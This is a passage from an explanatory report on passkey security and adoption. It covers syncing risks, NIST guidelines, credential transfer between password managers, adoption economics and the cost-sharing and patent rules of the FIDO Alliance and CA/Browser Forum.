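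The FIDO Alliance said that syncing was "not a change in the standard". The specifications had never forbidden it, and FIDO expected device makers to start doing it. Members who preferred hardware-bound keys therefore had no new rule to vote down, which made compromise much easier than it had been in the Forum's fights over certificate lifetimes. But it also meant that the three companies with the largest platforms mostly settled the matter, and websites had to decide whether to trust synced keys.

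As a concession to cautious websites, FIDO proposed that a site could ask for a second key, besides the synced one, that would stay on one device. If a customer logged in to her bank from a new phone, the bank would recognise her synced passkey but not the phone's own key, so it could ask for further proof once and then remember the phone. The bank would not have to rely entirely on Apple or Google to decide whose phone it was.

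### Whether a synced key is safe enough

The case for syncing is that most consumers would otherwise use a password, sometimes with a texted code, and a synced passkey is much safer than either. The fake bank page described above would fail against a synced passkey, just as it fails against a hardware key. The FIDO Alliance accepted that a passkey's security would now depend on the user's platform account. It argued that Apple, Google and Microsoft protect their accounts better than most websites can, because they look for suspicious logins and often require a second proof of identity.

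Critics reply that this moves the weak point to the platform account. Corella (2023), in *Overcoming the UX Challenges Faced by FIDO Credentials in the Consumer Space*, objected that a user adds a new device by logging in to the platform with a password, which a fraudster can phish. A fraudster who tricks a bank's customer into revealing her Google password no longer needs to trick her at the bank's website.

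The security company PhishU showed in May 2026 how this could work, according to @IT's *パスキー神話崩壊 Google Password Managerの同期機能を狙う新攻撃手法* (2026). Its fake page imitated Google's login and asked for the six-digit PIN that protects Google Password Manager. With the login and PIN, an attacker could add a device to the victim's account and use all the synced passkeys on it. Google emails the user about the new device but, unlike Apple, does not require approval from a device the user already owns. PhishU wants Google to require this approval. That would block the attack, but Google would then need another safe way to let people back in if they have lost their only device.

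A second attack starts with malware on the victim's computer. In August 2026 Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that such malware could misuse passkeys in Google Password Manager on some Windows PCs. In the worst case, it could copy all of them in a form that criminals could sell. According to Unit 42, one master key encrypts every synced passkey in the account, and there is currently no way to replace that key if it is stolen.

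Android Authority's *Think passkeys protect you from hacking and malware?* (2026) stresses that the attacks did not break the cryptography and that they require malware already running on the PC. This makes the attacks less significant, since malware can do a lot of damage whatever login method people use, for example by waiting until the user has logged in and then acting in the open account. But malware could not have copied a key out of a well-made security key and used it months later.

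Recovering from theft on this scale would also take a lot of work. A CA can, at least in principle, revoke a certificate centrally, but nobody can do that for a passkey. The user has to visit each website and remove the stolen passkey there.

The same malware and phishing would steal passwords too, so neither attack is a reason to go back to them. The attacks do suggest that one kind of passkey does not suit everyone. A synced passkey is a clear improvement for someone who shops online. An engineer who controls a company's servers has more to lose and an employer who can pay for two security keys, so hardware-bound passkeys are probably worth the trouble. PhishU also recommends them for users with high privileges.

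### Attestation and NIST's guidelines

A website that needs hardware-bound keys can check which kind it is getting through attestation, a signed statement about the device that holds the key. The device normally supplies this statement at registration. It can include the device's maker, its security features and the properties of the key. A company can use attestation to accept only the model of security key that it issued to its staff.

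Syncing makes attestation less informative, because a statement from the phone where a user created a passkey does not describe a laptop that later receives a copy. WebAuthn also has two simpler signals, which show a website whether a passkey can be copied off its device and whether it has been.

In W3C's *Update top level use cases to account for multi-device credentials*, a developer of website login software wrote that public services adding a security key to a password generally do not care about attestation and just want users to have something besides the password. Strict attestation could harm competition, because a site that accepts only a short list of approved products would shut out new password managers, even secure ones.

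NIST had to turn these arguments into rules for US federal agencies. It sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels. Level 1 allows a single factor, such as a password. Levels 2 and 3 require two, and at level 3 one of them must be a phishing-resistant key that nobody can export. Synced passkeys did not comply with NIST's older guidelines, so the agency published a supplement on them in 2024, as Biometric Update's *NIST issues guidance to fit passkeys into digital identity recommendations* reported. The July 2025 edition, by Temoshok and colleagues, allows synced passkeys at level 2 but not at level 3.

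| | Synced passkey | Passkey bound to one device |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a fake website | No | No |
| Survives the loss of a device | Yes, through the provider's account | No, so the user needs a spare |
| Private key can leave the device | Yes | No |
| Highest NIST level | 2 | 3, if the device meets the other requirements |

At level 2, the provider must encrypt the stored keys, only the user may have access to them, and the user's device must do the signing. The user must also pass a login equivalent to level 2 to reach the keys. This last condition only partly addresses Corella's concern. A service at level 2 must offer a phishing-resistant login but does not always have to require it, so a phisher may still be able to get at the synced keys.

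NIST is stricter about passkeys for agency staff than for the public. Staff passkeys must stay on managed devices and in accounts that the agency controls, and agencies should use attestation to check them. For public services, NIST advises agencies not to reject passkeys for lacking attestation or being synced. Consumer products often do not supply attestation, and people whose passkeys are rejected would probably fall back on a weaker method, such as a code sent by phone. NIST also warns that some providers let users share passkeys, so a valid login does not prove that the account's owner is the one logging in.

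Yubico's *New NIST guidance on passkeys*, which discusses the earlier supplement, argues that employers can avoid many of these extra controls by using hardware-bound passkeys. Yubico sells such hardware, but NIST's list of conditions supports the claim.

NIST's rules bind only federal agencies, though other organisations may choose to follow them. The rules allow passkeys that sync between devices for most purposes, but require keys that cannot leave the device where that protection matters most. FIDO can meet both needs because WebAuthn works with either kind of key.

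### Lock-in and the reply to it

Syncing also created a commercial problem. If Google stores all of a user's passkeys and the user cannot move them, switching password managers means creating a new passkey at every website. Passwords do not have this drawback because people can copy them by hand. PhoneArena's *iPhone users have had the freedom to do this with their passkeys* called Google's version "a soft form of lock-in dressed up as security".

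The suspicion is reasonable, because Apple and Google had pushed for synced passkeys and would benefit if customers found it hard to leave. But they also had a security reason not to offer a simple export button. Password managers traditionally export to an unencrypted file, so a fraudster who could not phish a passkey through a fake website could instead persuade the user to export all their passkeys and send him the file. *Switching Password Managers in 2026* (Mondello, 2026) gives this risk as the reason such a file was unacceptable for passkeys. Ricky Mondello works on logins at Apple and has helped with the transfer system, though he writes in a personal capacity.

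The companies needed a transfer that users could start easily and that never put a readable file in their hands. The FIDO Alliance acknowledged that no standard for this existed and published two draft specifications:

- The Credential Exchange Format sets out how to describe the data, so that one password manager can read what another has stored. It covers passkeys, passwords, notes and the secrets behind one-time codes.
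- The Credential Exchange Protocol sets out how to send the data securely between two managers, on the same device or on different ones.

Small rivals helped write the format, which makes the lock-in charge less convincing. The FIDO Alliance's *Credential Exchange Format* (2025) lists contributors from the password managers Dashlane and Devolutions as well as Google. A 1Password employee, posting on the company's forum as 1P_francine, said that 1Password had co-edited it. The smaller companies need a way to win customers from Apple and Google, and the alliance let them help design one.

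The format is now a Proposed Standard, but the protocol is behind schedule. Corbado, which sells passkey software, reported that the protocol was due to become a formal standard in early 2026. In June, the FIDO Alliance's *Download Credential Exchange Specifications* still listed it as a working draft.

Apple and Google went ahead with transfers between apps on a single device:

| | Apple | Google |
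|---|---|---|
| Where | iOS 26 and macOS 26 | Android |
| Available since | Autumn 2025 | 10 September 2026 |
| Password managers | Apple Passwords, 1Password, Bitwarden, Dashlane, DuckDuckGo, Devolutions and others | Google Password Manager, 1Password, Bitwarden and Dashlane |
| Where the user starts | In the old app | In the new app |

On an iPhone, the user selects what to export and picks the new app from a list the operating system shows in a protected window. After a face scan, the data go directly from one app to the other. On Android, the operating system finds the supported password managers on the phone, and the user approves the transfer in the old manager. Google announced the Android feature in Pralle and Desai's *Switching password managers is easy and safe on Android* (2026). Help Net Security's *Your passkeys can now move between password managers on Android* (2026) reports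 that Google has not explained what protects the data in transit or which Android versions have the feature. In May, Android Authority's *Google may finally let you move passkeys to another password manager* had linked the feature to FIDO's unfinished protocol.

Passkey supporters can now answer the lock-in objection much better than they could in 2022, but a way to move passkeys came late. iPhone users got one about three years after the first passkeys, and Android users got one a year after that.

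### What users still cannot move

Android users whose password manager is not among the four Google supports still cannot transfer their passkeys. Google has promised to add more partners but has not named them or given a date. Anyone leaving an unsupported manager has to keep the old app or create a new passkey at each website.

Moving credentials between an iPhone and an Android phone still takes extra steps, because both launches cover only transfers within one device. Someone leaving Apple Passwords could move everything to Bitwarden on the iPhone, sign in to Bitwarden on the Android phone, and then transfer it to Google Password Manager if they wish. A finished protocol should reduce this to one step if Apple and Google both adopt it.

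A transfer also leaves the originals in place. Mondello notes that exporting from 1Password deletes nothing there, and he advises people to keep the old app as a backup for as long as they can. This is sensible, but until the user deletes the old collection, two companies hold keys to the same accounts, and an attacker can get in by breaching either one. Someone who left the old provider because they no longer trusted it should delete the old collection right away and replace the passkeys for their most important accounts, since the provider may have kept a copy.

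Passkeys on a security key cannot be moved off it, because the hardware is designed to prevent copying. Owners therefore have to register each new key at every website, and should do so before they lose the old one.

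## Getting passkeys adopted by websites and users

Websites waited to support passkeys until their customers had devices that could use them, and customers had little reason to want passkeys while few websites accepted them. FIDO could not compel websites as browser makers can compel CAs, so it had to make passkeys worth adopting.

### When passkeys start to pay

Suppose an online shop has 1 million customer accounts. Passkey logins would cost it $200,000 a year to build and run. They would save it $2 a year for each customer who uses them, mostly on texted codes and help-desk calls. Suppose also that 40% of the customers whose devices support passkeys take them up. The dollar figures are only illustrative, but 40% is close to what large services now report. The shop's yearly gain is:

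1,000,000 × share of customers with a suitable device × 40% × $2 − $200,000

| Customers with a suitable device | Customers who use a passkey | Saving | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40,000 | $80,000 | −$120,000 |
| 25% | 100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 50% | 200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 90% | 360,000 | $720,000 | $520,000 |

Supporting passkeys becomes worthwhile for the shop at 25% uptake. Below that, the shop waits, as do other shops that make the same calculation. Above it, each new site that accepts passkeys gives people another reason to set one up, which makes adoption more worthwhile for the next site.

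The financial result depends heavily on a company's size. A shop with the same costs but only 100,000 accounts would lose $128,000 a year even if 90% of its customers had suitable devices. It would have to get its costs below $72,000 to come out ahead. It could do this cheaply by adding a "Sign in with Google" button and letting Google handle the passkey.

*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) scanned the 100,000 most popular websites with an automated browser and found passkey support at 20% of the top 100 sites but only 6.9% of those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. About three quarters of the supporting sites offered Google's sign-in. Cost is probably not the only reason for the gap between large and small sites, since large sites also attract more attacks and employ more security staff.

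### Support in devices and browsers

Apple, Google and Microsoft raised the share of customers who could use passkeys by adding support to products they already had. Google announced support in Android and Chrome in May 2022, Apple included it in iOS 16 and macOS Ventura that September, and Microsoft added it to Windows 11. Many people got passkey support through an ordinary software update, without choosing or buying anything.

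The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), a confidential survey of nine members including Amazon, Google and TikTok, reported that on average 93% of their accounts were eligible for passkeys. The 2026 edition covers 15 services and puts the figure at 90% of active accounts, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds*. The drop probably reflects the different mix of companies. Shrivastava's *Passkeys see uptake, but slow adoption keeps passwords in use for now* puts device readiness at 96%.

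On any of these figures, a large site is well past the break-even point in the example. Its gain now depends mostly on how many customers with compatible devices adopt passkeys and how much the system costs to run.

### What certification tests

A website that accepts passkeys relies on devices and software from many makers, and it cannot test them all. FIDO runs a certification programme to help with this. According to the questions and answers that accompany the FIDO Alliance's *The Passkey Pledge*, the programme covers servers, clients such as browsers, and authenticators, which are the devices or software that hold the keys. It has three main parts:

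- Conformance testing checks whether a product follows FIDO's specifications.
- Interoperability testing checks whether it works with other makers' products.
- Authenticators also receive a security level. The maker chooses the level it wants, and FIDO checks the product against the requirements for that level.

A separate programme covers fingerprint and face sensors. Accredited independent laboratories measure how reliably a sensor recognises people and whether it accepts a fake fingerprint or face, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance*.

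Certification is voluntary. Any website may use the standard without joining FIDO or buying certified products, though FIDO strongly encourages certified ones. This keeps the cost of adoption down, but it also means that users can infer little from a "Sign in with a passkey" button about the quality of the code behind it.

That code is often poor. For *The State of Passkeys*, Jannett, Mayer and colleagues built a tool that alters the messages in a passkey login and used it to try 15 types of attack on 103 websites. At least one attack with a high severity score worked on 53 of them. Eighteen sites had critical flaws through which an attacker could take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock users out.

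Certified server software would presumably prevent some of these flaws, but a product test cannot check how each website connects the software to its own accounts. CAs must pass a yearly audit, while FIDO has no equivalent for websites. An optional test for live websites, run by the same kind of independent laboratory that tests fingerprint sensors, would partly fill this gap.

### A shared name, design advice and a pledge

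FIDO now also encourages all websites to use the word "passkey" and a common icon, so that people who have used a passkey on one site will recognise the option on another.

In a survey for the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 90% of respondents were aware of passkeys, but some websites don't use the name. Bhardwaj and Sastry found login pages that instead offered "Use Touch ID", "Windows Hello" or "Biometric login", and the dating site Bumble labels its button "Quick Sign in". Some sites show no passkey button, and the option appears only when the user clicks the username field.

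FIDO publishes design guidelines to make the passkey experience more consistent across websites. Between January and May 2025, Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons checked 111 websites against the guidelines, looking at how people find, set up, use and remove passkeys. The experience still differed significantly from site to site, and several sites shared the same problematic designs.

The Passkey Pledge is FIDO's attempt to get companies to commit publicly. Each signer promises a good-faith effort over one year, and the goal depends on what it does:

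- a website that already accepts passkeys will act to measurably increase their use;
- a website that is still adding them will take measurable steps to enable them;
- a vendor with a FIDO product will act to increase passkey use through that product;
- a vendor still developing one will work to certify and launch it;
- an industry association will promote passkeys.

The pledge is weak because it isn't legally binding and has no numerical target, and a signer that makes no progress is only encouraged to explain what it tried. A website that raised passkey use from 5% of logins to 6% would have met it. FIDO mentions removing passwords only as one of several suggested steps. The pledge may still help staff who want passkeys persuade their managers, but FIDO would learn more from it if all signers had to publish the same figure, such as the share of logins made with a passkey.

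### Default prompts

Once customers have suitable devices, a website can increase passkey adoption most by asking them to create a passkey at a good moment. In the example, if 90% of customers had suitable devices and better prompts raised take-up from 40% to 60%, the shop's yearly gain would rise from $520,000 to $880,000.

Reittinger, Glas and Pernul (2026), in *Moving Beyond Passwords*, provide the best evidence that prompts work. They interviewed 15 experts to find promising designs and ran a randomised trial with 3,680 users of a commercial healthcare platform. Prompts significantly increased passkey adoption when they appeared at the right points. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the increase came from keener users who would have chosen passkeys anyway. The trial covered only one platform, though, and people may respond differently at a shop or a bank.

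Google has made passkeys the default, and the password manager Dashlane credits that change for Google's first place in its ranking of passkey use, according to Biometric Update's *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*. A few companies go further and set a deadline for requiring passkeys. LY Corporation will require them for Yahoo Japan users from spring 2027, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* reports.

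### How many people use passkeys

The published figures measure different things, and most come from companies that want passkeys to succeed:

| What the figure counts | Figure | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts that have a passkey | 38% | 2026 Passkey Index: average from 15 consumer services' own data (Biometric Update) |
| Successful logins that used a passkey | 36% | 2026 Passkey Index: services that reported usage (Biometric Update) |
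| Login attempts that succeeded | 93% with passkeys, 78% with passwords and traditional multi-factor methods | 2026 Passkey Index (Biometric Update) |
| People who have enabled a passkey on at least some accounts | 75% | Online survey of 11,000 adults in April 2026 (FIDO Alliance) |
| People who use passkeys most of the time or whenever possible | 49% | The same online survey (FIDO Alliance) |
| Dashlane users' logins made with a passkey | Google 28%, PayPal 18%, Amazon 17%, eBay 8% | Dashlane's own records, July 2025 to June 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine) |
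| Popular websites that support passkeys | 11.3% | Academic scan of the top 100,000 sites (Bhardwaj and Sastry) |

Only the last row is an independent academic measurement, and it counts websites that offer passkeys, whether or not anyone uses them. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as offering passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry include any site that offers Google's sign-in, because a user with a Google passkey can sign in there without a password. Their scan found 9,397 sites by that definition. Jannett and colleagues analysed 872 passkey-enabled sites, although their sources included a list of 18 million. Much of the difference probably comes from sites that support passkeys only through Google's sign-in.

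The Passkey Index covers real use, but only at companies that chose to adopt passkeys and share their data. The share of logins made with a passkey rose from 26% in the 2025 edition to 36% in the 2026 edition, but the group also grew from nine companies to 15, so the added companies may account for some of the rise.

The success rates have the same problem. Passkey logins succeeded 93% of the time in both editions, while the rate for other methods rose from 63% to 78%. Passwords are very unlikely to have improved that much in a year. The 2025 comparison also included logins through Google or Apple accounts, so the two editions may not compare passkeys with the same thing. Passkeys succeeded more often in both, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. People who set up passkeys may also be better with technology, and so less likely to fail with any method.

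Amazon says more than 500 million of its customers have enabled passkeys, according to the FIDO Alliance. Enabling a passkey takes one tap on a prompt, and the count presumably includes customers who did so once and then went back to a password. Among Dashlane's users, only 17% of Amazon logins used a passkey. The share may be higher among the general public, because Dashlane fills in passwords automatically, which removes one of the main reasons to switch.

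Shamas (2026), the FIDO Alliance's marketing chief, describes the 49% as nearly half the world's population, but the survey covered only adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services.

None of these sources measures the share of logins still made by password. In the 2026 Index, 64% of successful logins did not use a passkey, but some of those may have used an emailed code or another company's login. In FIDO's workplace survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, 57% said their staff mainly log in with a password, with or without a second step, while 30% named passkeys.

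### Why companies hold back

*Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?* (Lassak, Pan and colleagues, 2024) draws on 28 interviews with 32 people, held when synced passkeys were still new. The interviewees included security chiefs and login managers, both at companies that had adopted passwordless logins and at companies that had not. The sample covered 18 organisations, four vendors of login systems and six FIDO experts. The main obstacles to adoption were account recovery, inconvenience, technical problems, regulation and the company's security culture. Interviews can identify obstacles like these, but 28 are too few to show how common each one is.

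FIDO's 2026 survey gives some idea of that, at least for employee logins. It asked 1,011 organisations that still used passwords for their main reason:

| Main reason for not being fully passwordless | Share |
|---|---|
| Passwords plus a second step are good enough for now | 16% |
| Old systems may not be compatible | 16% |
| Worries about account recovery | 16% |
| Disruption for employees | 14% |
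| Compliance, policy or audit concerns | 13% |
| Lack of budget or priority | 10% |
| Lack of technical readiness | 9% |

No single obstacle dominates, so FIDO could not remove most of the resistance with one fix. Two years after Lassak's study, account recovery is still near the top of the list, even though 89% of organisations in the survey said they were confident they could restore access after an employee lost a passkey. Recovery is probably a bigger obstacle for consumer sites than for these organisations, because an employer can check a worker's identity in person or through a manager, which a website with millions of customers mostly cannot do.

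Waiting is also still a problem, though a milder one. Among 455 organisations that were not deploying passkeys, the most common reason for having no plans to do so within two years, given by 24%, was that they were waiting for the technology and standards to mature. Another 18% thought the business case was still too weak.

### The password that stays behind

A passkey protects an account only if an attacker cannot get in another way. Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion*, tested this at 50 major websites between August and October 2024. They logged in by each method a site offered, reset the passwords, and wrote down the results as logical rules. For a typical site with passkeys, the rules look like this:

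1. A passkey or a password opens the account.
2. Access to the user's email is enough to reset the password.
3. Therefore a passkey, a password or access to the email opens the account.

The attacker can choose the easiest of the three. Adding passkeys gave the website's customers a safer way to sign in but did not remove any of the attacker's options.

Of the 49 sites that allowed login with a single method, 48 accepted a password, 15 accepted a passkey, and none relied on passkeys alone. At 44 of the 49 (89.8%), someone who controlled the user's email account could get into their account on the site without anything else.

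A second login step doesn't always help. If a site asks for a password and a texted code but also lets people reset the password by text, a thief who takes over the phone number can reset the password, receive the code and log in. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind at major websites.

Websites keep these fallbacks partly for people who have lost every device with their passkeys. The FIDO standard has no recovery procedure, as 9to5Mac points out, so these people usually get a reset link by email. In the example above, 90% of customers have a suitable device, and the shop would lock out the other 100,000 if it removed passwords.

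Eurasia Review's *The World Is Going Passwordless* describes how a company benefits when it can stop accepting a password alone. In July 2022, three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attacker tried the passwords on the real system and failed, because Cloudflare also required a physical security key. If the key had been optional, as passkeys are at most websites, the stolen passwords might have been enough. The article also cites the 2024 takeover of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X as a case in which a temporary exception for recovery became a lasting weakness.

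Optional passkeys are probably still worth having. All eight companies in the 2026 Index that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after they introduced passkeys. These are before-and-after comparisons by the companies themselves, which may have improved other defences at the same time. But passkeys could plausibly have this effect, since someone who normally logs in with a fingerprint has fewer occasions to type a password into a fake page.

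Websites can reduce the remaining risk without locking anyone out. They could let customers with two passkeys on separate devices turn off their password, and delay email recovery by a few days while alerting the owner on every known device. The delay would annoy customers who had lost their phones, so it suits a bank account better than a shopping account. Nine of the 13 companies that answered the question for the 2026 Index plan to offer accounts without passwords within a year.

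An attacker who gets in through a fallback may also add their own passkey, and the owner may then change the password without noticing the new passkey. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to investigate Google, PayPal and LinkedIn accounts that an attacker had entered with a passkey. Websites could help by showing the full list of passkeys whenever someone resets a password.

### What governments have added

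Governments have promoted passkeys partly by using them. In September 2026, Singapore extended passkey logins to Android for Singpass, its national digital identity system. Public services can introduce passkeys to people who would not look for them, but few offer them yet. Bhardwaj and Sastry counted only 103 government sites among the 9,397 that supported passkeys.

Governments also set rules for proving identity online. India's updated rules for approving digital payments took effect in April 2026, and EU member states must offer digital identity wallets by the end of the year, according to Eurasia Review.

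Regulation can encourage or discourage passkey adoption. In FIDO's survey, 31% of organisations that had adopted or were considering passkeys named compliance among their three main reasons. But compliance was also the main obstacle for 13% of those that still used passwords, and Lassak and colleagues had heard the same complaint in 2024. Some of these companies may be subject to older rules that require a password and a second step.

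A regulator could avoid that conflict by requiring a result, such as a login that does not work on a fake website, without specifying the method. NIST's guidelines for US agencies come close to this, but an agency can follow them at authentication assurance level 2 and still offer a weaker way to log in.

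## Sharing the cost and handling free riders

Economists say a firm is free riding when it benefits from a shared security rule or login standard without helping to write it, sharing its cost or following it.

Mancur Olson gave the classic account of free riding in 1965. If a group's work benefits every member, each has a reason to leave it to the others, and if enough members do, the work doesn't get done. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises his conclusions that large groups need sanctions to overcome free riding, but that in a small group one or two members may want the result enough to contribute more than their share. The paper's example is the chemical company Du Pont, which has so much to lose from its industry's bad reputation that it gains from improving it even if smaller firms do nothing.

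The Forum and FIDO have both relied on a few keen members. Google and Apple proposed the three most ambitious ballots on certificate lifetimes, and Google brought FIDO a working security key design. Whether a few such members are enough depends on how all the members' efforts combine.

### Two firms and three kinds of security

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three cases, in which security can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, the effort of the weakest member, or the effort of the best one. Varian used general formulas, but simple numbers give the same results.

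Suppose that a breach would cost a large firm $10 million and a small firm $3 million. Either firm can buy units of security for $1 million each. The table shows how the chance of a breach falls as the level of security rises, and how much each further unit saves the firms on average:

| Level of security | Chance of a breach | Saving to the large firm | Saving to the small firm | Saving to both |
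|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | | | |
| 1 | 40% | $4.0m | $1.2m | $5.2m |
| 2 | 15% | $2.5m | $0.75m | $3.25m |
| 3 | 6% | $0.9m | $0.27m | $1.17m |
| 4 | 3% | $0.3m | $0.09m | $0.39m |

On its own, the large firm would stop at two units, because the third costs $1 million and saves it only $0.9 million. The small firm would stop at one.

In the total-effort case, the two firms' units are added together. The large firm buys two. A third would save the small firm only $0.27 million, so it buys none and free rides. A third unit would save the two firms $1.17 million combined, which is more than it costs, but neither will pay for it.

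In the weakest-member case, both firms are only as secure as the firm that has bought less security. The small firm buys one unit. The large firm also buys one, because a second would be wasted while the small firm stays at one. If both bought a second unit, the large firm would gain $1.5 million after costs and the small firm would lose $0.25 million, so the small firm refuses.

In the best-member case, only the higher of the two firms' efforts counts. The large firm buys two units and the small firm buys none. As in the total-effort case, a third unit would be worth its price to the two firms together but not to the large firm alone.

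| Case | Large firm buys | Small firm buys | Chance of a breach | Chance if they acted as one firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2 | 0 | 15% | 6% |
| Weakest member | 1 | 1 | 40% | 15% |
| Best member | 2 | 0 | 15% | 6% |

The weakest-member case has the worst result, although both firms pay the same and neither is obviously free riding. The firm with less to lose sets the security level for both, and the large firm cannot raise that level by spending more on its own security. The large firm could pay the small firm a little over $0.25 million to buy the second unit, or the two could adopt a rule that requires it.

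Varian showed that a rule works here if it sets a standard of care and makes a firm that falls short pay the other's losses after a breach. Suppose a court sets the standard at two units. If the small firm stayed at one unit, it would owe the large firm an average of $4 million (40% of $10 million), so it would rather pay $1 million for the second unit. Making one firm pay for every breach, however careful it had been, would not work as well. This kind of security needs both firms to spend, and the other firm would have no reason to because it would get all its losses back.

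A standard helps even when both firms are willing to buy. If each expects the other to buy nothing, neither will buy, because a unit bought alone has no effect. With a public standard, each firm knows what to expect of the other.

If security costs some firms more than others, adding members makes the system safer in Varian's total-effort case, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that can provide security cheaply. In the weakest-member case, adding members makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that finds security expensive and does little. Identical firms would not have this problem, because they would all choose the same level of security, and it would be the right level for the group.

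### Which case fits certificates and which fits specifications

Web certificates come close to the weakest-member case, because a failure at one CA endangers the customers of all the others. eMudhra resembles the small firm in the example, because certificates were a minor part of its business and it had much less to lose than a specialist CA. The Baseline Requirements serve as the standard of care, and browsers penalize a CA by distrusting it, in place of the court's penalty.

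The fit isn't perfect. Extra effort by Google or an outside researcher does make users safer, because public logs and emergency blocks in browsers limit the damage when a CA fails. But these measures mostly help after the failure.

Writing a specification is closer to the best-member case. Once one group of engineers has produced a good text, everybody can use it, and a second, weaker draft adds nothing. FIDO's other members did not have to repeat the work that had gone into Google's security key. But a firm like Google may do less than would be best for everyone, because it considers only its own benefit.

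Varian noted that many systems mix the three cases. Reviewing a draft is closer to total effort, since each extra reader may find another fault. Getting rid of passwords is also closer to total effort, because every site that stops accepting them leaves fewer reused passwords for thieves to steal.

### Who leaves the work to others

Most of the firms that use the two bodies' texts, including websites and some CAs, did not help draft them. This does little harm, because an extra user adds nothing to the cost of drafting, and FIDO in particular wants as many websites as possible to use its work.

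Members that vote but do no work are a bigger problem. In the Forum, most members can wait for someone else to draft a text and then vote on it by email. Nearly half of the issuers that withheld their support from Ballot 185 in 2017 had suggested no improvement. Some may have had nothing to add or no staff to spare, but the proposer still had to guess what they would accept.

A CA can also benefit from the reputation of the whole group. Browsers treat certificates from careful and careless CAs the same way, and few visitors know which CA a website uses. A careless CA can therefore charge for trust that its competitors' spending helped create. If it fails, its competitors will also come under some suspicion.

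Websites free ride on one another in login security. A site that keeps weak password logins saves the cost of replacing them, while other sites bear part of the losses when thieves steal its passwords. The online shop in the earlier example counted only its own savings, not any fraud that passkeys would prevent at other companies, so it would adopt passkeys later than would be best for everyone.

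### What the members pay

The CA/Browser Forum has few costs to share. It has no corporate status, so its bylaws rule out funds and bank accounts. Members pay for its websites and mailing lists through voluntary contributions. A member that hosts a meeting may suggest a fixed charge per participant for rooms, refreshments and a dinner, and participants pay the host directly. Interested parties pay nothing to take part but cover their own expenses.

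Member companies mainly contribute labour. Their employees chair the meetings, draft the ballots and answer objections, presumably on company salaries. This costs the Forum little and leaves no dues for anyone to avoid. But companies that can afford to assign someone to the work have the most influence over the text, and the Forum has no budget to hire a replacement if those companies lose interest.

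To vote, a Forum member must also belong to at least one working group, declare its participation and sign the patent agreement. A member that doesn't sign a revised agreement within 90 days of a request drops to probationary status and may attend meetings but not vote. Each working group's charter must also specify when a membership ends. These conditions exclude firms that won't accept the group's obligations, but they don't require a member to write anything.

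FIDO charges for membership instead. The FIDO Alliance's *Become a Member* lists January 2026 rates for associates, the lowest level, of $3,250 a year for those with up to 100 employees and $18,000 for those with more. Three years earlier the rates were $2,750 and $16,500, so they have risen by 18% and 9%. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Membership Agreement* (2020), a member that doesn't pay loses its membership 30 days after a written notice, unless the board gives it more time.

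FIDO also earns money from certification. These are the main prices in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certification Fees* and the FIDO Alliance's *Biometric Certification Fees*:

| What the company buys | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Functional certification of an authenticator | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Functional certification of a server | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Authenticator certification at security level 1+ or higher | $9,000 | $13,500 |
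| Certification of a biometric component | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Interoperability testing on demand | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Non-members pay 50% more than members for every certification in the table. A small vendor that certifies one authenticator saves $3,000 as a member, slightly less than its dues. If it also certifies a server in the same year, its savings exceed its dues by $2,750. A company with more than 100 employees would need six functional certifications a year to break even, so it must join for other reasons.

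FIDO reserves other benefits for firms that pay. All members may use the "FIDO Alliance Member" trademark and take part in joint marketing. Sponsor and board members may also join any working group, where they can shape a specification and see it early. Members pay between $4,000 and $42,000 to sponsor FIDO's October 2026 conference, and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Co-Marketing Prospectus* (2026) lists at least one sponsorship level as open only to members.

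Certification is probably FIDO's best defence against free riding by vendors. Anyone may build a product from the specifications without paying, but only a company that passes the tests and pays the fee can sell it as FIDO certified. The FIDO Alliance claimed in 2023 that companies around the world were demanding certified products when they invited bids. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, but where the claim is true, a vendor that skips the fee loses sales. Websites usually have no product to certify, so they pay nothing. This is sensible because FIDO needs websites to adopt passkeys, and a charge would discourage them.

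Dues and fees don't stop a member from paying and then doing nothing. FIDO handles this through its participation rules, which determine whose votes count and which sponsors can apply for a board seat.

### When a member owns the patent

A member can also use patents to exploit the others' cooperation. If a CA owned a patent on one way of checking who controls a domain and said nothing while the Forum made that method compulsory, its competitors would have to use the method or lose their place in browsers. The owner could then charge them far more than the method was worth before the vote.

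In both bodies, a company that joins a working group agrees to license its "essential" patents for that group's rules free of charge. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the rules without infringing it. The licence is open to anyone in the world, including firms that never joined, and the obligation continues after the company leaves. The owner may demand the same free licence in return, and may suspend the licence of a firm that sues it over essential patents. These two conditions stop a rival from using the group's patents for free while charging for its own.

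The CA/Browser Forum adopted this arrangement in 2018 through *Ballot 206*, with all 16 issuers and all five browser makers voting in favour. The ballot tied the obligation to participation in a working group instead of membership in the whole Forum, so a company risks its patents only in the areas where it chooses to work.

A participant can still keep a patent out of the promise by filing an exclusion notice during the patent review that follows the vote. The process then runs as follows:

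1. The company names the patent and the section of the rule that it covers, and the Forum publishes the notice. The company may refuse a licence altogether or offer one for a fee. It cannot exclude a patent on text that it contributed itself and that became part of the rule.
2. The notice automatically voids the vote that members have already held.
3. A patent advisory group meets, under a chair who has no connection with the patent's owner. It may conclude that the concern is resolved, look for a way around the patent, ask for more information, consider other licence terms, or recommend that the Forum drop the proposal or withdraw an existing rule.
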